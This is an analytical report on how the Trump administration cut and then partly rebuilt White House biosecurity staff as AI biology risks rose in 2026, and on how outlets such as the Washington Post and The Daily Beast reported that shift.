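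The government's own estimate supports O'Brien's claim that the stockpile and related programs were short of money under Biden. During Biden's term, ASPR projected a shortfall of $46.4 billion for all medical countermeasure work from 2023 to 2027 if funding stayed at the 2023 level. The concern about antitoxin is also reasonable, because vaccines and antibiotics may not save someone who already has large amounts of anthrax toxin in the blood, and no company will keep making an antitoxin that the government has stopped buying.

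Biden's budget requests give little support to the claim that he was unusually neglectful. The *FY 2025 President’s Request* from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) put his last request for the agency at $138 million above the 2023 level. He also proposed $10.5 billion in one-time money for it. These figures cover all of ASPR, so his officials could still have planned to cut particular stockpile purchases, but Congress shares the blame because it never approved the $10.5 billion.

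The shortfall did not shrink under Trump either. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) updated the estimate in July. Agencies said they needed $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 but would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The gap is about $11 billion a year, compared with about $9 billion in the Biden-era estimate. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same work, so the increase matters less than the fact that a large gap remained.

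Both estimates are also closer to wish lists than to budgets, because they record what agencies would like to have without requiring them to choose. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations told CIDRAP that the new one lacked a cohesive plan. Even the companies that sell countermeasures ask for far less. Their trade group, the Alliance for Biosecurity, sought $1.4 billion for BARDA in its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), which listed the official estimate of need as nearly $8.9 billion. Congress provided BARDA with $1.05 billion.

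O'Brien's argument doesn't rebut Friedrichs's, because a president can inherit a poorly supplied stockpile and also lose the people who decide what it should hold. O'Brien himself wanted Trump to ask for more stockpile money in 2027 and to fund the small team that runs it. Trump's April 2026 request to Congress kept money for maintaining the stockpile but would have cut $356 million from the agency that manages it.

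## What changed in the summer of 2026

Two specialists returned to the White House in July 2026 because of Ebola, but advances in AI led to the wider turn toward biosecurity that The Washington Post described a month later. That spring, officials had seen that new AI models could break into computer networks, and they were paying more attention to what such models could do in biology.

By December the administration had finished its rules on risky research and on DNA orders. It had also signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that mentions biosecurity. It had not announced a new biosecurity team or any results from the initiative that Politico reported in August.

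### What is documented

Most of the events behind the shift are on the public record, but there is much less evidence for the private briefings and the new initiative.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI warns that its coming models could help novices create biological threats | Company statement |
| July 2025 | OpenAI holds a biodefense summit with government experts | Company statement; attendance from the Post |
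| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Published plan |
| Spring 2026 | New AI models prove able to hack into networks | Public statements by companies and officials |
| May 2026 | OpenAI opens its biology model to some government partners | Company statement |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump issues an order on AI and security | Published order |
| August 2026 | Science publishes work on viruses designed with AI | Published paper |
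| By August 2026 | OpenAI holds a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies | One anonymous person |
| August 2026 | The White House starts an initiative on biological risks | Politico's report, which the Post summarized in one sentence |
| Fall 2026 | Trump and AI companies sign an accord | Signed agreement |
| November 5, 2026 | The White House releases its DNA screening policy | Published policy |

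The administration was concerned about biology before it became alarmed about hacking. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan called for enforced screening of DNA orders, which had been one of the center's main recommendations. This supports the White House's statement to the Post that it had been working on the subject for more than a year. In 2026 the work became more urgent, and officials grew more willing to oversee AI companies.

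### Models that could hack

Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, alarmed Washington. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes how quickly senior officials reacted. In April, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about security. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent called in the chief executives of the largest banks. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change."

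Trump's order followed on June 2. It directed agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to be "covered frontier models," with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could then choose to share those models with the government before release.

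The White House announced in July that the Treasury Department would lead a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find and fix software flaws, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026).

This was a real change for an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day, but sharing models was voluntary. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still promising to secure AI without new regulations, according to the headline of CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*.

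The June order also did little about biological risks. Because the NSA's test measures hacking, a model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the system. Biden's order had avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for biological models.

The government had an office for testing the biological abilities of AI models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to evaluate cybersecurity and biology risks. But the June order gave its parent agency only a consulting role, and Horizon described the center's future as uncertain.

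Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expected biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon, though many others doubted it. If Ball was right, the government would need the offices that handle biological incidents, which the administration had emptied or cut.

### What the companies found in biology

AI companies had been warning about biological risks from their models for about a year before Mythos. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it took extra precautions because the model might help spread biological and nuclear threats, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month later, OpenAI said it expected its next models to reach a "High" level of biological capability.

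OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a model as High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's rule is not to release such a model until its safeguards reduce the risk enough. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High.

The "High" label was partly a precaution. OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praised the company for applying the label without definitive evidence of risk. That is a sensible safety policy, but it means the label alone doesn't prove that a novice could have made a weapon with ChatGPT agent's help.

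By August 2026, newer models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.6, had become better at advanced biological research, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That month, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that such research abilities could help people develop weapons unless it added strong safeguards, and that it kept these abilities out of general use in its most capable model.

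There was also some evidence of misuse. In the fall, Anthropic disclosed five cases involving biology and banned the accounts. In one, a researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals and causes illness beyond the lungs and airways. Panjabi, the former head of the NSC's biosecurity directorate, found this worrying because H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but does not yet spread easily between people. The researcher may not have meant harm, since scientists also study these questions to prepare for a pandemic.

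Safeguards also have drawbacks. Private researchers complained that Anthropic's limits on biology were too strict, and the company loosened them in August 2026. Stricter limits at American companies would do nothing about models from elsewhere. OpenAI reported in July that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the same kinds of protection. OpenAI competes with those models, so it has a commercial reason to say this, but a company that releases a model for download gives up much of its control over how people use it.

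### Viruses designed with AI

In August 2026 the journal Science published a study in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses. The viruses infect bacteria, not people. Such viruses are common in nature, and doctors have used some to treat infections that resist antibiotics.

The paper mattered because scientists had used AI to make something new that worked outside the computer. Many earlier warnings were about information, such as a chatbot explaining something a determined person could find in a library. But the result does not show that AI can design a virus that causes a pandemic. Such a virus would also have to infect human cells, withstand the immune system and spread from person to person, and scientists can't safely test those abilities the way they can test a virus on a dish of bacteria.

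Defenses that look for known threats can miss new designs. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers described how they had used AI to create digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing safety checks missed. They then patched the gap. Encouragingly, they found the weakness before any known attacker used it, but their work also shows why somebody in government has to keep screening rules up to date.

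### How close is the danger?

Scientists disagree about how serious the risk is, when it might arrive, and which kind of AI matters most. Chatbots could help people with little training complete difficult laboratory work, while specialized design tools could help experts create pathogens that existing surveillance would not detect.

CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century, and that chatbots could soon lower the information barrier much further. RAND researchers concluded that attackers have the advantage, because an attacker can try repeatedly while the authorities have to stop every attempt.

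Skeptics put more weight on the physical work. The Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Livermore summarized one such article in its reading list for a biosecurity workshop. According to the summary, AI lowers some barriers, but the biggest obstacles are testing and delivering a weapon. The article recommends concentrating intelligence and defenses on a few capable and motivated states instead of preparing for a general arms race.

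Panjabi accepted Bill Gates's claim that AI crossed a threshold in biology in 2026, but wrote that a person with a design still needs synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that "AI has not yet dissolved those barriers." Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards published in August, told Owens that capabilities were advancing fast but that most of the dangerous thresholds had not been crossed. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks told the Post that the worst fears were "a ways out" and that there was time to prepare.

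The dispute depends largely on how much of laboratory work people can learn only by doing it. A novice can read in a protocol that cells must be kept healthy, for example, but an experienced technician can see when the cells are about to die. If AI can teach that judgment, or if automated laboratories make it unnecessary, the skeptics' strongest argument will weaken. Researchers can test whether AI can teach it by giving novices harmless tasks that require similar skills and comparing those who have AI help with those who don't. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was investing in such studies.

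The government has good reason to rebuild the White House staff early, even if the danger is a few years away. Julia Curlee estimated that a new NSC official needs 12 to 18 months to learn the job, so the government can't wait for proof of a threat before it starts hiring. David Relman, a Stanford professor who worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, told the Post that he was "getting very frustrated."

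Experts who want action still have to decide what the safeguards should do. The RAND study proposed nine measures, including limits on who can use the most sensitive biological data. Guerra acknowledged that much of this data is public because biologists use it to cure disease, and suggested levels of access for legitimate scientists. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) wrote in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that safeguards are also hard to build when nobody knows how some AI systems will act.

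### OpenAI's dealings with the government

OpenAI briefed the Trump administration in the summer of 2025, when its models were approaching the High level. That July it invited more than 50 government experts to its San Francisco headquarters to discuss how AI could help defend against biological threats. It had announced the meeting as a summit for government researchers and nonprofits that would also explore the risks of misuse. The government therefore had a detailed warning in the same month that Gerald Parker left the NSC and his directorate lost nearly all its staff.

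In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and medicine. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives approved developers sponsored access to the model to build defensive tools. The program also opens the model to selected US agencies and allied governments.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names several early partners:

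- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to screen DNA orders by what a sequence does
- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which wants help in choosing promising countermeasures
- the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model in engineering proteins
- the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccines, including for the Ebola epidemic

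The company told Buntz (2026) on background that it had already briefed the White House and several agencies on this approach and was moving to bring in public health agencies. So its 2026 contacts with officials began by late May, well before the Post reported a "recent string of briefings" on biological risks.

Only one anonymous person described those later briefings to the Post, which named none of the half-dozen agencies. But an OpenAI spokesperson said on the record that the administration had "increasingly prioritized" the issue and that the company welcomed the partnership. The account is therefore credible, although it doesn't cover what officials learned or did afterwards.

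The government seems to have been slow to adopt the model. In May OpenAI wrote that it was extending access to selected government partners, but in August the Post still described giving officials access as the company's aim. Some agencies may have been using it by then. OpenAI's June action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), set out broader goals, such as detecting threats sooner and developing countermeasures faster.

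OpenAI is an awkward source of advice because it is warning the government about a danger while offering a product to counter it. (The Post disclosed its own content partnership with the company.) The warning may still be right, and the company knows things about its models that outsiders can't easily learn, but officials need their own experts to judge what it tells them. Livermore and the other national laboratories still have many such experts, but the White House had few people who could turn their advice into policy.

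Independent groups were calling for similar technology. In July, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities, after a public meeting on the subject in June. It recommended that the government invest in AI for disease surveillance and countermeasures, and in testing AI models.

### The Pentagon's countermeasure work

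A former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID-19 vaccine program, is involved in the Pentagon's use of AI to speed up defenses against pandemics and biological warfare. The Post did not name the official or give a budget.

Part of the work involves antibodies, proteins that help the immune system recognize a virus. A virus can change enough that an existing antibody no longer sticks to it. The Pentagon's researchers analyze billions of small changes to antibodies to find ways to respond to new forms of the coronavirus. No laboratory could make and test that many, so software that picks out a few hundred good candidates could save a lot of time.

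The approach is well suited to threats nobody has seen before, which NIH's leaders had cited as one of the problems with stockpiling. But software speeds up only the early steps. A promising antibody still needs animal studies, human trials and manufacturing, which require money and staff at agencies such as BARDA, whose budget Trump wanted to cut. The Pentagon had not announced a finished countermeasure from this work by December 2026.

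### The initiative Politico reported

Politico reported in August that the White House was launching an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a top official at the health department. The Post repeated this in The Philadelphia Inquirer without naming anyone or describing their tasks.

The cybersecurity office is the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross led. It was an unusual choice for a biological project, but the office had reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, so its staff already dealt with the AI companies. The health department official would presumably bring the medical knowledge that the office lacked.

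The arrangement also suggests that the White House had few other options. A few years earlier, the NSC's biosecurity directorate would have been the obvious place for such a project. The cyber office had only a few dozen employees for its many duties, and some of its AI staff had recently left, according to Horizon.

The White House does not appear to have announced a leader, budget or product for the initiative by early December. The November DNA screening policy dates back to Trump's May 2025 order, so the initiative, which began 15 months later, does not deserve credit for it. Officials may have done useful work in private, or the initiative may have become part of the broader AI effort that began in the fall.

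### The accord and the new task force

The accord that Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed in the fall of 2026 covers biology only in general terms. Companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls on risks that include biosecurity, with monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. The accord is voluntary. According to Panjabi, it leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

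Panjabi wants the government to decide in advance which events should trigger action, as his NSC team did with bird flu. Two such events would be someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert, and a customer ordering a dangerous DNA sequence that AI had designed. He also wants independent tests of models before release and tools for tracing AI designs. His plan needs officials who can recognize the triggers when they occur.

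The accord led to some further steps. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards will show whether the accord's mention of biosecurity has any practical effect.

In early October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of a White House task force on AI. The task force had 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its conclusions were not due until early 2027. Clayton can draw on intelligence about foreign weapons programs, but Congress had ordered the closure of the center that used to coordinate that intelligence.

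*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible role in the project. If officials left out an agency clearly relevant to hacking, the much weaker biosecurity offices may also have struggled to be included.

### Staffing after August

The administration tried to bring in technical staff in 2026, mostly for cybersecurity and AI. Trump's June order directed the government's personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring, and a companion memorandum created a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on. Neither measure was designed to replace the specialists who had left the NSC and OPPR, though some of the outside experts may know biology.

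Outside experts saw little improvement. In September the Atlantic Council was still urging Trump to restore the White House's biodefense capacity and update its national strategies. At the end of October, Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argued that the government still had to rebuild its expertise. Both were arguing for more staff, so they had no reason to play down the shortage, but the White House did not respond by announcing new hires.

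The White House also lost Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had coordinated the agencies working on AI for about eight months. After she left the post, the White House had to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. A small project on biological risks is easy to neglect during such a change, especially if it has no full-time staff.

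The White House's two known biosecurity specialists, Sara Brenner and Rachel Idowu, had both arrived before the Post's August report on the effort to rebuild. Unless others joined without an announcement, Brenner's planned move to the FDA would leave the White House with fewer specialists than it had at the time of that report.

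## How the press described the turnaround

Many people learned of the turnaround from a single Washington Post article, published on August 17, 2026, or from other outlets' summaries of it. The Post had good evidence that the White House had lost its biosecurity specialists, but much less evidence that it was replacing them. Some of the summaries didn't make that difference clear and added mistakes of their own.

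### Who told the Post what

Most of the staffing claims in the report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, come from four anonymous former officials. Three of them gave the peak figure of 30 staff, and all four described how the team shrank after Trump's return. All but one had worked for both Trump and Biden. A scientist who had also served under both presidents, apparently a fifth person, said the change of administration had disrupted biosecurity work more than usual.

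An unnamed official answered for the White House by email. One person familiar with OpenAI's meetings described its briefings to the government. The Post also quoted the experts Paul Friedrichs, David Relman and Crystal Grant. It drew on the Council on Strategic Risks for budget figures and on Politico for the new White House initiative.

Reporters had few documents to work from. Goodman explained in March 2025 that the public could request OPPR's records but not the NSC's, which a separate law protects from disclosure. Outsiders therefore lost one way to check who was doing pandemic work when it moved to the NSC.

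Earlier accounts still support much of what the former officials told the Post. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) reported the collapse of the NSC team a year before the Post did. Nikki Romanik, OPPR's former deputy director, described the empty offices on the record in Think Global Health. By early December 2026, the support for the Post's main claims was as follows:

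| Claim | The Post's source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| As many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security under Biden | Three former officials | No independent count |
| At times, nobody there worked only on biosecurity | Three former officials | STAT and Think Global Health described nearly or completely empty offices in mid-2025 |
| A few temporary staff filled in | Three former officials | STAT found one part-time employee; little is public about the others |
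| The White House emptied OPPR, then revived it | None given | Think Global Health on the emptying; NOTUS on the revival |
| The White House closed the NSC's health security unit | Two former officials | STAT found the unit without a leader |
| Reorganizations broke up units at ODNI and Homeland Security | None clearly given | Laws of December 2025 and April 2026 |
| The administration missed its deadline for new DNA screening rules | None given | Trump's May 2025 order, which set the deadline |
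| Biden's screening rules were inadequate | White House official | Outside experts agreed in part |
| OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies | One person familiar with the meetings | OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the administration |
| The White House was starting an initiative on biological risks | Politico | No announcement |
| Biodefense spending peaked in 2024, then fell slightly | Council on Strategic Risks | Main health accounts changed little through 2026 |

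Some of this support may not be independent. Only a few dozen people ever worked in these offices, so the same former officials may have spoken to STAT, NOTUS and the Post. Romanik's signed account is stronger evidence, and so is the White House's statement to NOTUS that an official on loan from HHS was leading OPPR.

The figure of 30 is the easiest to mistake for a confirmed fact, because the Atlantic Council repeated it in September without attributing it to the Post. A reader who saw both articles could think that two organizations had counted the staff.

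### The White House's answer

The White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening Biden's DNA screening policy, which the official called inadequate and technically limited. The criticism had some merit. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wrote that Biden's framework did not fully deal with split orders, in which a customer buys pieces of a dangerous sequence from different companies. Each company sees only a harmless-looking fragment and cannot tell what the customer ordered elsewhere.

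The replacement policy may not solve this either. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt warned in November that someone could still order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them.

The official did not answer the Post's questions about staffing, so the White House left the most damaging part of the story undisputed. That doesn't prove every detail, but the White House could have denied the story, as it did a year earlier when it called a similar STAT report "fake news."

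The Post was slightly wrong to describe the old screening policy as "designed to require companies to screen buyers." The policy bound only federally funded researchers, but readers could easily have concluded that Trump had put an industry-wide rule in doubt.

The Post's statement that the new screening rules had "yet to appear" was correct in August but out of date by November 5. NOTUS reported on July 27 that the new research policy was still unfinished, and HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) announced it the next day.

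### The Post's partnership with OpenAI

The Post disclosed in the article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The partnership matters because OpenAI comes across well in the article, which reports that the company warned the government early, hosted a summit on biological defense and was offering officials a special model. An OpenAI spokesperson's praise for the administration is also some of the article's best evidence that officials were taking more interest.

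The partnership gives little reason to doubt the rest of the report. The staffing claims came from former officials, and earlier reporting supports many of those claims. The Post also wrote that companies' safeguards are imperfect. But the partnership matters for judging the passages on OpenAI, and the retellings in The Daily Beast and The Jerusalem Post left it out.

### "Aims to rebuild"

The Philadelphia Inquirer republished the Post's article under the headline "Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise," though the Post's own headline may have differed. "Aims" is a careful word, since an administration can aim to rebuild something before it has hired anyone. But "rebuild" suggests that the administration planned to restore what it had cut, and the article contains no such plan.

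The Post's first sentence makes a more modest claim, that the White House was "working to strengthen safeguards," which could mean better rules without more staff. That fits the White House's email, which was about policy. The photo caption goes further than either, saying that the administration cut back sharply on biodefense research "until now." But the Post also reported that the administration had proposed further spending cuts, so the cutting had not clearly stopped.

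Most of the article is about losses. The evidence of rebuilding is OPPR's revival, the OpenAI briefings, Politico's report, the Pentagon's work on antibodies and the administration's policy work. The Post cautiously introduced the briefings and the initiative as "signs that officials are taking additional interest."

Ebola prompted OPPR's revival, so the revival is poor evidence that fear of AI was driving the recovery. The order to rewrite the DNA rules also came about a year before the new models' hacking abilities alarmed officials. Only the recent briefings and perhaps the initiative fit the headline's explanation well, and these are the least well sourced.

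The Post also left out some evidence of rebuilding, including Rachel Idowu's return to the NSC. It covered the new research policy mainly as a source of complaints from scientists, although the policy called for an interagency group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, as Nextgov had reported in July. Neither step was large, but both were more concrete than a series of private briefings.

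### How The Daily Beast retold it

The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* turned the Post's cautious account into a story of panic and humiliation. It said the administration was in a "full-on scramble" to repair its cuts and suggested that the White House's biosecurity researchers "shouldn’t have been fired."

The Post reported that the team dwindled amid cuts and reorganizations and that the White House removed OPPR's staff, but it did not write that anyone was fired. Many of them had left for ordinary reasons. Political Wire's *White House Pandemic Office Loses Half Its Staff* (2025) quoted TIME's report, three days before the inauguration, that more than half of the office's 18 staff were leaving. Friedrichs told Goodman that other organizations had lent OPPR its staff and kept paying them, and that nearly all had since moved on to other opportunities.

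"Fired" may still be accurate for some people, especially at the NSC, where the White House removed staff in several rounds. But "researchers" is wrong for most of the team, whose main job was coordination.

The Daily Beast also wrote that Trump had shut a health security unit at the National Security Agency, but the unit was at the National Security Council. The mistake places the cut at an intelligence service, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, instead of the White House. It is especially confusing because the agency does have a role in the administration's AI policy, testing models' hacking ability.

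The Daily Beast wrote in a photo caption that the White House was "in talks" with OpenAI about repairing some of the damage. The Post had reported only that the company briefed officials on biological risks. A briefing does not imply, as talks about repairs would, that the White House had accepted that its cuts did harm and was looking for a remedy.

The Daily Beast left out the revival of OPPR and Politico's report of a new initiative. Its only specific example of the administration taking the danger more seriously was the OpenAI briefings, which rested on one anonymous source. It used the strongest language of any of these outlets but gave less of the evidence for a change of course than the Post did.

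### Smaller changes in other retellings

The Jerusalem Post stayed closer to the original but made several small changes that were significant together. Its page description said the administration was reviving biosecurity efforts "years after" slashing them. Trump had been back in office for less than 19 months, and OPPR had been empty for about a year when Sara Brenner took over. The longer gap makes the turnaround look like a late admission of failure, even though some of the cuts were still under way in 2026.

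It also wrote that OPPR "was reopened in the spring." The Post's ambiguous wording could be read that way, but the evidence points to early July. The earlier date makes it seem that the White House reacted to the epidemic within weeks.

The Jerusalem Post listed the closure of OPPR and the NSC unit "in addition to" the loss of the biosecurity team. Those offices almost certainly supplied most of the team, so a reader could count the same losses twice. The Jerusalem Post also cited the Post as reporting that experts thought OPPR's reopening was not enough. Former officials had told NOTUS this, but the Post's article doesn't say it.

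The Jerusalem Post garbled its summary of the White House's email. The Post reported that the official did not answer questions about staffing. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the official called Biden's policy limited, "saying it did not address questions regarding staffing changes," which misrepresents the official's failure to answer as a criticism of Biden.

Translated coverage also lost some of the caution. Darth Sahara's (2026) headline on the Russian technology site iXBT, *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов*, said the United States "is strengthening" biosecurity because of AI. The description under the headline more accurately said that the earlier AI restrictions and genetic screening rules still had no full replacement.

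A database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also covered the story. Its entry, *US Biosecurity Team Cuts Heighten AI-Driven Bioweapon Risks*, reasonably classifies the story as an "AI Hazard," meaning a credible risk that has not yet caused harm. But software wrote the entry's summary, which states as fact that the cuts weakened American defenses. The summary also credits experts' warnings with "prompting efforts to rebuild," whereas the Post had linked the shift in officials' attitude to the new models' hacking abilities.

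The entry is a summary of the news. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organization's official view.

### The same cuts as a pandemic story

For a year and a half, journalists had mostly described these cuts as a threat to the country's readiness for pandemics. TIME reported early in 2025 that OPPR had cost about $2 million to run the previous year. Biden officials worried that without it, agencies and states would fail to coordinate in the next outbreak.

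Goodman's CNN report that March focused on bird flu. She found that the new administration had made lower egg prices a leading goal of its response, whereas OPPR had concentrated on tracking infections and protecting people and animals. The report does not discuss AI. Raj Panjabi gave her a relatively favorable view of the NSC, saying its strong policy process made it easier to get things done.

STAT treated Gerald Parker's resignation that July as a sign of wider disorder. hogvet51's *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness as We Choke Our Basic Research* quotes an extract in which an anonymous former Biden official said "we are flying blind." Talking Points Memo focused on the fact that Parker had resigned without ever formally holding the job the press said he held. Its writer thought this captured the second Trump administration better than almost anything else in six months.

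NOTUS reported a turnaround three weeks before the Post did, under the headline *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely.* NOTUS wrote that the two appointments suggested the White House wanted a larger role in responding to outbreaks, and that Idowu's suggested a focus on Ebola. The article did not mention AI. One former official compared the country to a soccer team that had lost half its players to red cards and still had to play Argentina, Spain and Brazil.

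The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* drew a bleaker conclusion from the NOTUS report, that the administration was "not prioritizing pandemic preparedness." NOTUS presented Brenner's appointment as a weak recovery, while The New Republic presented it as proof of neglect. Three weeks later, the Post included it as one item in its account of a rebuilding effort prompted by AI.

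All of these descriptions are defensible, since one experienced official is better than none but still far too few. But a story's subject affects what readers expect. Readers of a pandemic story will ask whether someone is coordinating the Ebola response, which someone was doing by July. Readers of a story about AI-designed weapons will ask who is checking DNA orders and advising the president on new AI models, and Brenner's appointment does little to answer that.

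The Atlantic Council put AI on a longer list of dangers, alongside Russian and North Korean weapons programs, natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. It also warned against treating any reorganization as decline. That warning usefully corrects coverage that counts closed offices without reporting where their duties went, but it doesn't undermine the Post's main finding, because that finding was about staff.

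### Does "reversal" fit the August reporting?

The clearest change of direction the Post described was officials' new support for government checks on unreleased AI models. The checks were voluntary, but it would be fair to call this a reversal, a word the Post did not use in its article.

The August reporting does not show that the administration had changed its mind about the biosecurity cuts or begun to undo them, although the word suggests both. Nobody quoted for the White House said the cuts had been a mistake, and no outlet reported a plan to restore the NSC team to its earlier size.

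The administration had also never said that it was giving up on biosecurity, and its public position had hardly changed. In May 2025, while Parker was struggling to hire, the White House promised that its research order would keep the country ready for biological threats. In August 2026, it again promised better policy and avoided the subject of staff.

A careful reader in August could be confident that the White House had lost nearly all its biosecurity specialists and had started to replace a few. The reader could also reasonably believe that officials had become more worried about AI and biology, because OpenAI said so on the record and the administration had just ordered agencies to monitor the subject. "Renewed interest" describes this better than "reversal," which would have required at least a named official in charge of the new effort, with a budget and staff.
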